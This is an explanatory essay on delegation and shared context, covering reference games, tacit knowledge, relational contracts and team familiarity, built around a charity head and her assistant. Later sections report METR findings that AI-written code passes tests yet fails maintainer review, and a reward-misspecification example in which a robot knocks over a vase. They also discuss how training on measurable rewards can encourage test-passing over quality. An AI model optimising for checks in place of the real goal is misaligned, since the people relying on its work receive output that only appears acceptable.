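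People's descriptions get longer again with a new partner, so a theory in which they ignore who they are talking to misses part of the pattern. So does a theory in which they start afresh each time, because their first descriptions get shorter from one partner to the next. At the charity, a new hire who hears three colleagues refer to "the blue report" can reasonably expect a fourth to know what it is.

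### From naming things to giving instructions

In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (2021), McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues studied a task closer to delegation than naming a figure is, in which one person told another how to build something. They compare this to training a cook. At first you tell him to melt the butter and then stir in the flour, but later you can tell him to make a roux.

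In the experiment, an "architect" saw a picture of two towers, each made of four blocks, and typed instructions to a "builder" who couldn't see it. The builder could not reply, but the architect could watch each block go into place. Each of the 49 pairs built 12 scenes over four rounds. The scenes used only three different towers, so each pair built the same towers repeatedly.

*Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that architects began by describing single blocks and gradually switched to describing whole towers. One architect first gave a longer set of instructions that included placing two blocks horizontally, side by side, and by the last round just asked for an "upside down U". On average, references to single blocks fell from 7.3 per scene in the first round to 3.6 in the last, while references to towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Average accuracy improved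 from 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Different pairs' vocabularies also became less alike.

McCarthy and colleagues built a model to explain the switch. Each simulated person has a library of building steps and can add a longer sequence to it as a single step. The model penalizes each addition, so adding a sequence is worthwhile only if it makes the towers seen so far much quicker to describe. A tower is therefore added only if it keeps recurring. The architect then decides whether to use a short name for it, since the builder may not know what the name refers to.

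Simulated architects set to favor brevity strongly had replaced nearly all their block-by-block instructions with shorter ones by the third round, but the builder made more mistakes. Those given no preference for brevity kept describing individual blocks even when a shorter instruction was available. Real architects fell between the two. The head makes the same trade-off the first time she asks for "the usual letter" without listing what goes in it.

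Maeda and colleagues followed up with 20 pairs who used both speech and gestures. The instructor and builder wore augmented-reality headsets in separate rooms. The instructor recorded spoken messages and hand movements, and the builder played them back while building a LEGO tower. The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the fourth.

In the first round, instructors described the blocks and mentioned a name for the tower only near the end. In later rounds, they mentioned the name early. Of the 20 builders, 19 placed the blocks one by one at first, but by the last round 11 put the whole tower together before setting it down.

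Instructors shortened some parts of their instructions more than others. Each tower appeared in a new position every time, and by the last round instructors were much more likely to give its position in both words and gestures. They used some of the effort they had saved to describe what had changed. A head who says "same as last time, but open with the merger" likewise spells out the change.

### When two firms merge

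Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), studied the value of shorthand by taking it away from miniature "firms", each consisting of a manager and an employee. They were following economists who see a company's culture partly as a shared code. Both members of a firm had the same 16 photographs of offices. The experimenter chose eight, and the manager described them so that the employee could pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more they both earned. They swapped roles after every round.

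Over 20 rounds, the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48. One pair first described a picture at length as two men and a woman looking at charts on two computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who taught them both.

In each of 11 sessions, Weber and Camerer then merged two firms. A manager from one firm described the pictures to his old employee and a new one from the other firm at the same time. The average time rose to 130 seconds. The new employee in the second example did not know who Uday Rao was, so the manager had to find another way to describe the picture while his old employee, who did know, waited.

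The merged firms improved, averaging 61 seconds over the last five of their ten rounds, but they were still slower than the separate firms, which had averaged 52 seconds just before the merger. Group size does not explain the gap, since groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs. People also kept some of what they had learned before the merger, since the first merged round took about half as long as the first round of the experiment.

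Before the merger, participants forecast the merged firm's average time over the ten rounds. They could see both firms' times for all 20 earlier rounds and could earn money for an accurate forecast. On average, they expected the time to rise from 52 seconds before the merger to 69, but it rose to 86. The slowdown was 34 seconds a round, twice what they had expected. These participants had struggled through the early rounds themselves. Weber and Camerer suspect that someone who joined later, when the shorthand already worked well, would be even more optimistic.

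Participants also tended to blame each other. In one merged firm, the manager kept telling the new employee to look for the coffee mugs, his old firm's name for one of the photographs. Her firm had named the same photograph after a cupboard in the back, so she asked whether there was one. There was, but he said he didn't know and told her to just look for the mugs.

On a nine-point scale of ability at the task, employees whose firm had been taken over gave their old manager an average of 6.7 and their new one 4.8. Members of the other firm recognised that the new employee had the harder job, but still rated her lower than they rated each other. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only 11 mergers, and three of the employees preferred their new manager. Still, it is easy to mistake a lack of shared experience for a lack of ability. If the assistant leaves and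 his successor's first letters are poor, the head may conclude that the successor is less capable, when he just hasn't had the five years of corrections she gave the assistant.

### What the games leave out

The players in these games all want the same result. Weber and Camerer note that their experiment leaves out conflicts of interest, and they mention earlier games in which one player had a reason to hide information from the other. Players in those games were much less successful at developing a shared language. An assistant who runs one of the charity's projects might prefer a letter that makes that project look good, even after twenty letters have built up a shared shorthand.

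The games also involve few trade-offs beyond speed against accuracy. The head wants to be candid with her funders, but she wants them to renew their grants. Her assistant may know which letter she means by "last time" and still not know how much candour she would give up to keep a funder. Weber and Camerer similarly call agreement on names for pictures a huge simplification of culture, which usually includes values and norms as well as ways of doing things.

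Finally, every round of these games has a right answer, and the players soon find out whether they got it. The director can see the correct order of the cards before he speaks, but the head often doesn't know what is wrong with a draft until she reads it.

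## Standards people can apply but cannot state

The head can tell that a draft sounds too self-pitying, but a stranger told only that would not know which sentences to change.

Polanyi built a theory of knowledge around cases like this. He remarks at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell, and his first example is recognising a face. We can pick out someone we know among a million people, but we usually can't say how. *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that this defines tacit knowledge only negatively, as what we can't tell. We still need to know why we can't tell it.

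*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains why people can apply standards they cannot state by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing. We can attend to it, or rely on it while attending to something else. A cyclist relies on small muscular movements while attending to the ride. Someone who sees that a friend is upset relies on details of the face while attending to the mood. Someone judging a letter relies on the choice and order of words while attending to how the letter will come across. People can describe what they attend to but are often unsure what they rely on.

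Listing the details may not help much. In Polanyi's time, the British police had a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness picked those that looked most like the suspect's, and the police combined them into a picture. Polanyi remarks that even this picture could only serve as one clue among others.

### Not yet written, or impossible to write

"We cannot tell" can mean that nobody has written the standard down yet or, more strongly, that nobody could ever write it down completely.

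Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of what a cyclist does, and elsewhere he gave a formula for balancing a bicycle. But people could ride before anyone had worked this out, and the formula is not much use to a beginner.

One of Polanyi's arguments for the strong claim is that we have to attend to the details to state them, and they then stop working as they did when we relied on them. If you say "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, the word loses its meaning. This seems right about the moment of performance, but the head can go back over a draft afterwards, and someone else can study her edits. Polanyi himself thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided we then put it back together.

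He also argued that teaching always leaves a gap for the pupil to bridge. A teacher who explains a word by pointing at an example relies on the pupil to work out what the example is meant to show. A pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. This argument is convincing, but it applies to every instruction. Even "keep it to one page" leaves the assistant to decide whether he may shrink the margins. No specification is complete, then, but pupils often do bridge the gap, so the argument doesn't establish that any standard is beyond a capable delegate.

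### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides it into three kinds, according to what stops people from stating it. He defended the division against two reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011).

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but people may be keeping it secret or may not realise that someone else needs it. The donor's wish for anonymity is an example. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe another from the early days of a new type of laser. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down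 above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, and they didn't have to know that the length mattered. The explanation became common knowledge only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is hard to state because of how human bodies and brains work. A baker who delegates the kneading can show an apprentice how, but can't fully describe what his hands do. Collins believes science could in principle explain such skills. The apprentice would still need to practise, but an engineer might be able to use the explanation to build a kneading machine.

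Collective tacit knowledge consists of judgments that depend on what a community accepts. Collins says machines can do much of a master baker's work, but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The right tone for the funder letter is at least partly this kind of judgment, because how frankly a charity can describe a failure depends on what funders and other charities are used to, and this changes. Collins thinks nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may find a way tomorrow.

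Most work involves all three kinds, and they feel the same to the person who has them. If the head says she can't explain what is wrong with a sentence, she may simply not have been asked the right question.

### Whether a machine needs the rule in words

Polanyi's observation suggests an argument that people cannot delegate such work to machines:

1. Delegators cannot put some of their standards into words.
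2. A machine can follow a standard only if somebody has put it into words or code.
3. Therefore, machines cannot follow those standards.

In 2014, the economist David Autor called the gap between what people can do and what they can explain "Polanyi's paradox", and used it to account for which jobs computers had replaced. Employers had automated much routine office and production work because programmers could write clear rules for it. They had made much less progress with work that requires persuasion or creativity, or with manual work in which people must adapt to their surroundings.

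The second premise is true of software that follows handwritten rules, but it fails for systems that learn from examples. Collins (2024) explains in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* how a neural network can learn to recognise a letter of the alphabet. It starts with random guesses, and training adjusts its weights to favour the better ones, so nobody has to define the shape of an A. AlphaGo, a program that learned from large numbers of games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Language models can now often tell an apologetic sentence from a candid one without being given a rule.

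People can apply standards they cannot state. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his view that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master doesn't explicitly know.

So the premise should be that a machine needs either a statement or suitable examples. That requirement is much easier to meet, but it is still an obstacle. The head has only about twenty old letters and her edits to them, and learning one person's taste from so little is harder than learning what most people like. Examples also reflect the judgments of whoever supplied them. Collins quotes Alan Blackwell's remark that the performance of image recognition systems "appears human because it is human", since they learn from pictures that thousands of poorly paid people have labelled.

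Machines can sometimes do a task well without learning the human standard for it. Computers came to beat chess grandmasters, at first mainly by calculating further ahead. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that this would never happen, because he thought grandmasters saw the board as a whole in a way that calculation couldn't match. But chess has rules that determine who has won, whereas only the head and her funders can judge whether a letter has the right tone, so the delegate has to learn their standard or something very close to it.

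### Living in the community

Collins has a stronger objection, which holds even though the second premise fails. He accepts that neural networks learn without explicit rules and thinks this brings them much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI was. But he thinks collective knowledge belongs to groups. People acquire it by taking part in a group's life, largely through conversation. A language model learns mainly from written text, which omits much of that conversation and records the rest after a delay.

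Collins tested how experts judge whether a paper is worth reading, a decision they might well want to delegate. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. One remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they chose not to study the paper further. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that it seemed a typical anti-relativity paper, of a kind whose time had passed.

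Collins and Thorne argue that such judgments come from years of talk within a closed group. They allow that a model might reach the same verdict from statistical patterns in the literature. But those patterns would count against any radical idea, and physicists sometimes give one a hearing. Collins and Thorne give the example of Joe Weber, who got a hearing when he claimed that one type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than people had believed.

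The best reply comes from Collins's own research. He argues that someone thoroughly immersed in a group's language can pass for a member without doing the group's work. His evidence comes from "imitation games", in which people from one group answer questions while pretending to belong to another. Collins also learned a great deal of gravitational-wave physics by spending 45 years among the physicists. If conversation can teach this much, the model's problem is that it lacks access to the conversation, which somebody could provide.

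Collins and Thorne concede that one can imagine a model inside such a group, learning from what people say. They think it would still miss something, as Collins did, because neither had first served a general apprenticeship in physics. They also warn that if speech of all kinds became training data, nobody could control its quality the way scientists control who joins their discussions. That worry is reasonable for training on everyone's conversations, but it matters less for a charity that gives a model the transcripts of its own meetings.

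The reply seems right, but a transcript is a poor substitute for being there because it won't show, for example, a trustee wincing at a sentence. A model that reads the transcript afterwards is also much like the matcher in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment who watched by video and never took part in the conversation.

### Getting standards out of people's heads

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka calls the conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge "externalization". A well-known example from his work with Hirotaka Takeuchi is the home bread machine that Matsushita, now Panasonic, began developing in 1985. The team had trouble with the kneading, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and the team called this a "twisting stretch".

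The phrase described part of the baker's skill and gave the engineers a target, but not a design for the machine. They spent a year experimenting, with Tanaka on the team, and added features such as ribs inside the container to hold the dough. The phrase also leaves out the baker's sense of what counts as a good loaf, so somebody still had to judge the bread.

A more direct approach is to interview experts, as AI researchers did in the 1980s and 1990s to build "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from what the experts said. According to Collins, this captured the experts' rules but not their ability to recognise when breaking one was legitimate. The rules also went out of date unless someone kept updating them.

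Showing people their own behaviour can draw out more. Stephen Henry, a physician and one of the two reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal, filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and then interviewed them about the recordings. Most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, things they had failed to notice at the time. Some patients recognised aspects of how they communicated for the first time. One patient could say that she liked her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one, but Henry doubts that anyone could turn such judgments into a general formula for satisfying patients. An assistant might similarly learn a lot by going through an old draft with the head and asking about each change.

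Some software teams now write down their standards as instructions for AI tools. *Encoding Team Standards* (Garg, 2026) recommends asking senior engineers what makes them reject a change immediately, which mistakes they correct most often, and similar questions. Their answers become instructions that the whole team shares and updates. On one project, this revealed that two senior engineers had different ideas of what made a security problem "critical". They had never noticed because they reviewed different pieces of work. A less experienced developer who used the new instructions caught a missing permission check in their first review.

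Garg calls this knowledge tacit, but says of the typical senior engineer, "Ask her to explain and she can." Much of it is therefore relational in Collins's sense, which is probably why writing it down works. The written version leaves out the engineer's sense of when a rule shouldn't apply. Garg warns that overly prescriptive instructions raise false alarms in unusual cases and get in the way of legitimate alternatives. This is one engineer's experience, without measurements, but a written rule from the head to "never apologise" would probably cause the same problem if the charity lost a funder's money.

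### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Researchers can use programming to measure the gap between the standards people have stated and those they apply on sight. Automated tests check whether code does what it should, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and fits in with the rest of the project.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a small comparison of this kind in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation,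 and three had formatting problems or similar faults. Only one had an error in its core function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with actual maintainers. Four of them, from three projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches were written by AI.

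The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. METR also estimated the length of task at which each model would succeed half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes of human work based on test results, but only about 8 based on the maintainers' decisions.

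Only some of these rejections involved unstated standards. Maintainers chose a main reason for each one from three options. Two covered plain errors, where the patch didn't properly fix the problem or broke something else. The tests had missed these faults, but any competent programmer would want them fixed. The rejections that involved unstated standards fell under the third option, code quality, which covered wordy code, bad style and failure to follow the project's conventions.

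Even the code-quality rejections don't support Polanyi's strong claim. Many projects write down some of their conventions, and METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems. The projects in the August study were well documented and all their discussions were public, so the agent broke some rules it could have looked up. METR also says Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, although GPT-5 was substantially weaker there than Anthropic's models. The five models in the March study came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and current ones probably do better.

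Training may explain part of the gap. The August update points out that developers often train models with rewards that a program can calculate, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. A model trained this way gets no direct reward for writing code that is pleasant to read. METR suggests that language models might provide that reward if they can judge code well enough.

Maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average. The age of the problems and the lack of the usual automatic checks may explain some of the rejections. But METR also sees some subjectivity in judging whether a nearly acceptable patch is good enough, much as Garg's two engineers had different ideas of "critical", and a delegate cannot fully satisfy a standard that people apply inconsistently.

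METR cautions against treating this as a fair comparison between people and AI, because the agents had one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually revise their work after getting feedback from a maintainer. The assistant also learned the head's taste from feedback, by seeing which of his sentences she changed.

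## What familiarity is worth in organisations, and where it misleads

When the head of the charity hired her assistant, she could not have listed the letters he would write over the next five years. The youth club had not yet closed, and the donor who wanted anonymity had not yet given anything. She offered a salary, and he agreed to do what she asked, within limits that neither of them fully spelled out.

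Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, distinguished this kind of agreement from a sales contract. In a sales contract, the parties name the task in advance, as when the charity pays a freelancer for one letter. An employment contract lets the employer choose the tasks later, when she knows what she needs. The worker takes a risk by accepting, because the employer might choose tasks that suit her but make him miserable.

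Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, tested this trade-off with money at stake. An employer offered a worker one of the two kinds of contract. Only after the worker had accepted did they learn which of two equally likely situations they were in. There were three possible tasks, with these payoffs in points:

| Task | Cost to the worker | Revenue in situation 1 | Revenue in situation 2 |
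|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 130 | 190 | 230 |

The sensible choice for an employer who can wait to see which situation arises is task 1 in the first and task 2 in the second. Either way, the revenue exceeds the worker's cost by 160 points. A sales contract can at best fix task 2 in advance, which yields 40 points in the first situation and 160 in the second, or 100 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 60 points on average. But an employer who can wait can also demand task 3, which earns him 30 points more than the sensible choice and costs the worker an extra 90 or 130, depending on the situation.

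Employers nearly always announced that they would not demand task 3, but this wasn't binding. When players could not recognise each other between rounds, employers demanded task 3 about half the time. Workers became wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40%. When players had fixed identification numbers, workers could refuse to deal again with an employer who had exploited them. Far fewer employers then abused their position, and more than 80% of contracts were employment contracts. Even among strangers, though, about half of the employers' choices had been fair, so the prospect of future work wasn't the only restraint.

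### Why nobody writes down every case

A longer contract could in principle protect both sides by stating what the worker must do in every situation. If ten things at the charity could each go one of two ways in a quarter, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would never occur. At one minute per combination, the head would need about 17 hours to write instructions for a one-page letter. She could save time by grouping similar cases, but she would still have to think of the ten things.

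Frydlinger and Hart make the same point about companies that outsource important work under long-term contracts. Anticipating everything that might happen is too hard, so even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

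They also list reasons for leaving gaps on purpose. A term is of little use if no court could check whether someone had kept to it, and "make the letter sound candid" would be hard to enforce. People may also prefer to wait until they know more. Someone who notices a gap may also keep quiet out of self-interest, because raising it would reveal what he knows. For example, if the assistant also runs a project that is about to miss its target, he may avoid asking how the letter should treat missed targets.

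### What people use in place of a contract

Economists offer several accounts of what fills these gaps. One is that people in the same organisation know things that outsiders don't. According to Weber and Camerer, *Corporate Culture* (Crémer, 1993) defines culture as the knowledge that a substantial share of a firm's employees have in common, but that the population the firm recruits from does not. In Crémer's model, a firm has to coordinate its response to messages from outside, and this costs less when employees share more knowledge, because they spend less time communicating.

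This kind of knowledge lies between what every fundraiser knows and what only the head and her assistant know. The new hire can learn much of it from colleagues before he writes anything for the head, including which funder hates jargon and why nobody mentions the 2019 gala.

But knowledge of the past does not settle what to do about something new. Kreps, an economist who wrote about corporate culture in the 1980s, thought that economics lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) summarises Kreps's answer. In most jobs, the employer decides how to handle whatever comes up, and employees accept this as long as they trust her to be fair. But when something unforeseen happens, the employer and employees may have no shared idea of what would be fair. Kreps's solution is a principle that everyone in the organisation knows and expects the others to apply.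 He called such principles "focal", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. Lewis later built on Schelling's puzzle about two people trying to meet in New York.

Suppose the charity has a principle that funders should hear bad news from the charity first. Nobody wrote it with a burst pipe at the food bank in mind, but the assistant can tell from it that the flood belongs in the letter. He can also use it to judge the head's decisions. If she moves his project's failure to the top of the page, he can see that she is applying the principle and not punishing him. Kreps thought both uses mattered, because subordinates need to know the principle to check whether their superiors are following it.

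### Promises that no court enforces

Even if everyone understands an agreement, someone may be better off breaking it. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract if people keep it because of what they would lose in future by breaking it. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) sets out a simple model of when such agreements hold.

Suppose the letter always reports how many people the charity helped. Collecting new figures takes the assistant 15 hours, which he could save by adjusting last quarter's figures instead. Those 15 hours are the one-time temptation, *t*. If he adjusted the old figures, the head would find out and check all his later work, which would take up two hours of his time per letter. The gain per period from keeping her trust, *g*, is therefore two hours.

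The future may matter less to him than the present. Let δ be the weight he puts on next quarter compared with this one, so that the quarter after next has a weight of δ², and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). He does better by collecting the figures if

g · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ t

If δ is 0.9, the left side is 2 × 9 = 18 hours. That is more than 15, so he collects the figures. If δ is 0.85, it is only 11.3 hours, and he would gain by cheating. The break-even point is t/(g + t), or about 0.88. (Gibbons and Henderson write the condition with an interest rate in place of δ, but it is equivalent.)

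If the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship might end, δ is the probability that he will still be writing the letters next quarter. If that probability is 90% every quarter, he can expect to write nine more letters, but at 85% he can expect to write fewer than six. A modest rise in the chance that he will leave is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Real people are less calculating than this, and many assistants would be ashamed to invent figures however much they stood to gain. Gibbons and Henderson deliberately leave such motives out, and prefer to call what remains "assurance" rather than trust. The model also assumes that the head will certainly catch an assistant who invents figures and will never forgive him.

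Still, behaviour often changes in the direction the model predicts. Gibbons and Henderson describe an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. A study of 161 countries from 1960 to 2006 counted 98 cases in which a government nationalised foreign-owned oil assets. Governments were more likely to do this when oil prices were high, which gave them more to gain from breaking their agreements.

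The temptation to cut corners also varies at the charity, and the assistant has more reason to do so in a quarter when he is also organising the annual dinner. In one version of the model, two parties can handle this by cooperating fully when temptation is low and only partly when it is high. The head might trust his figures in a normal quarter and ask to see the spreadsheet in a busy one, without either of them treating the request as a breakdown in trust.

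### Believing a promise and understanding it

Gibbons and Henderson call the problem described so far one of credibility, meaning whether people will believe a promise. They distinguish it from clarity, meaning whether people understand the promise. They think a manager might in principle acquire credibility at once, whereas clarity may take time.

Assembly-line workers at Toyota can pull a rope, the andon cord, to report a problem, and doing so may stop the whole line. Even if a new manager could convincingly promise never to punish anyone for using it properly, workers would still have to learn which problems justify pulling it and how a supervisor will react to an honest mistake. Workers and supervisors have to learn this together because each side relies on the other's judgment.

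Each person also has to know what the other could do and how much the other values each outcome. Gibbons and Henderson call this relational knowledge and distinguish it from knowing how to do one's own task. It is hard to acquire, partly because people in a successful relationship rarely see what would happen if one of them broke the agreement.

People can also think they understand each other when they don't. After the European bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, all investment banks did poorly for two years. First Boston's bankers received bonuses similar to those at rival firms, and nobody complained. In the third year, First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse raised the bonuses but still paid less than those rivals.

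The bankers thought the agreement was to match market pay, whereas Credit Suisse thought it was to pay for performance. For two years, both rules had led to the same bonuses. When they no longer did, Credit Suisse kept to its own rule, and many prominent bankers left.

In a case like this, it can be hard to tell a misunderstanding from a broken promise. If the assistant puts his own project's failure in the last paragraph, he may have misread the head's wishes or he may be protecting himself. If he misread them, she could explain the rule again, but that wouldn't help if he is protecting himself, because he already knows the rule. A long history helps her tell the difference, because she has seen where he puts bad news about other people's projects.

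### The vase in the way

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Like a contract, it reflects what developers want only in the cases they thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in reward functions are therefore routine and largely unavoidable, and that better engineering alone won't remove them.

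Their main example comes from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for moving boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person whose contract paid only for moving boxes would walk around it.

According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the difference is that the written terms are only part of the person's contract. Courts and customs supply implied terms, including one against breaking the client's property. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they make the agreement, so the client can safely forget to mention the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a machine delegate would need some way to draw on the same norms.

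Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the machine could only do this by predicting how a particular community would judge an action in its context. They treat this as a different problem from learning one person's preferences, because norms emerge from interactions among many people. They don't think developers could program in a list of norms instead, which would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely.

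They wrote this before language models had learned about norms from vast amounts of text. A current model would normally know to avoid the vase, so part of what they asked for now exists. But the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed many of the expectations that nearly everyone in a community would share. Even a model that knew every norm would not know from those norms whether this head wants the bad news first, because law and custom allow either order, and many charities put it last.

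Norms also affect a human delegate partly because he has something to lose. The formula for relational contracts assumes a delegate who cares about the next quarter, and it isn't clear that a language model does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent of guilt, in which the machine counts it as a loss when it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. Another possibility comes from Kreps's theory, in which, as Itoh points out, the firm has the reputation, so even managers who will soon leave have a reason to protect it. Similarly, a user might rely on a model because the company that sells it would lose customers if the model behaved badly. That is a weaker reason for care than the assistant has, since the company will probably never hear about one charity's letter.

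Rewarding an AI system for what is easy to measure can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Training a model only on whether its code passes automated tests carries a similar risk.

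### Surgeons, nurses and programmers

In theory, familiarity should be valuable, but its value is hard to measure. People who have worked together for a long time also tend to be more experienced, and managers may keep teams together because those teams perform well.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided part of this problem by studying heart surgeons, who often operate at more than one hospital. A surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations he had recently done there, but not with the number he had done elsewhere (quoted in the blog Healthcare Economist, 2009). If only general skill mattered, practice at one hospital should also have helped his patients at another.

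A surgeon brings the same training to every hospital, so a difference in general skill can't easily explain this. But hospitals may send more patients to surgeons who are already doing well there, which would produce some of the same pattern. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with a hospital's assets, but describe their evidence as preliminary. These assets could include equipment as well as staff, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from knowing particular people.

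In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) used American insurance records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the particular doctors who looked after the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience, a typical difference between cases, reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%. If 50 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, this would save five to seven of them. Patients also used fewer medical resources, so the doctors weren't getting better results just by doing more.

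Not every team shows such a benefit. Kelly, Propper and Zaranko's *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital* found that more hospital patients died when nursing teams were short of nurses with a lot of general experience or experience of that hospital organisation. It found no clear benefit from experience with a particular team or location. Perhaps nurses rely more on routines shared across the organisation, so a nurse who knows these can join any team. If so, a charity with good written routines would lose less when an assistant leaves.

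In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied project teams at an Indian software services company. They measured familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together. More familiar teams performed better, while members' years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance. That makes general experience a less likely explanation, but managers' habit of keeping successful teams together could still account for some of the result.

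In the smallest comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. At that rate, a fix that takes a maintainer 10 minutes would take a contractor 50 minutes to three hours.

This was a small set of fixes at one organisation. Unlike the study of surgeons, the comparison also involved different people, so some of the gap could come from the maintainers' greater skill or effort rather than their knowledge of the code.

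Even the part that does come from familiarity is mostly not about preferences. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. Their example is a maintainer fixing a bug. He can guess the cause from similar past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether his organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. Only the last of these is about what the delegator wants. An AI system could learn much of the rest by reading the code and its history.

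Kwa and colleagues also tried to predict how well AI models would do on the same fixes from the length of task the models could usually complete elsewhere. The predictions were consistent with the results when the researchers measured a fix's length by the contractors' time instead of the maintainers'. The models of early 2025 were therefore more like capable outsiders than colleagues. Current models can complete much longer tasks, but a model that starts a session without notes is still an outsider.

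These studies measured deaths, project results and time, not how well one person knew another's preferences. Those outcomes also depend on equipment, routines and technical knowledge. The studies make it plausible that the assistant's five years are worth a lot, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing the head's taste.

### When closeness misleads

Familiarity also makes people less careful. In *The Closeness-Communication Bias* (2011), Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues used a version of the grid task, in which a director asks for objects and the participant can see some that the director can't. When the director was a friend rather than a stranger, participants were more likely to look at and reach for an object that only they could see.

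In two further experiments, people tried to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous phrase and judged whether the listener had understood. They overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues think people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they have to, but are less careful to do so with someone close.

The tasks took away most of the advantages of a shared past, since knowing someone for years doesn't reveal which slots in a grid he can see, so the results don't mean that strangers understand each other better overall. But delegation includes situations like this. If the head reads a worrying email from a funder and then asks for "the usual letter", she may expect her assistant to understand why this one needs special care, even though he hasn't seen the email. She would probably have thought to forward it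 to the new hire.

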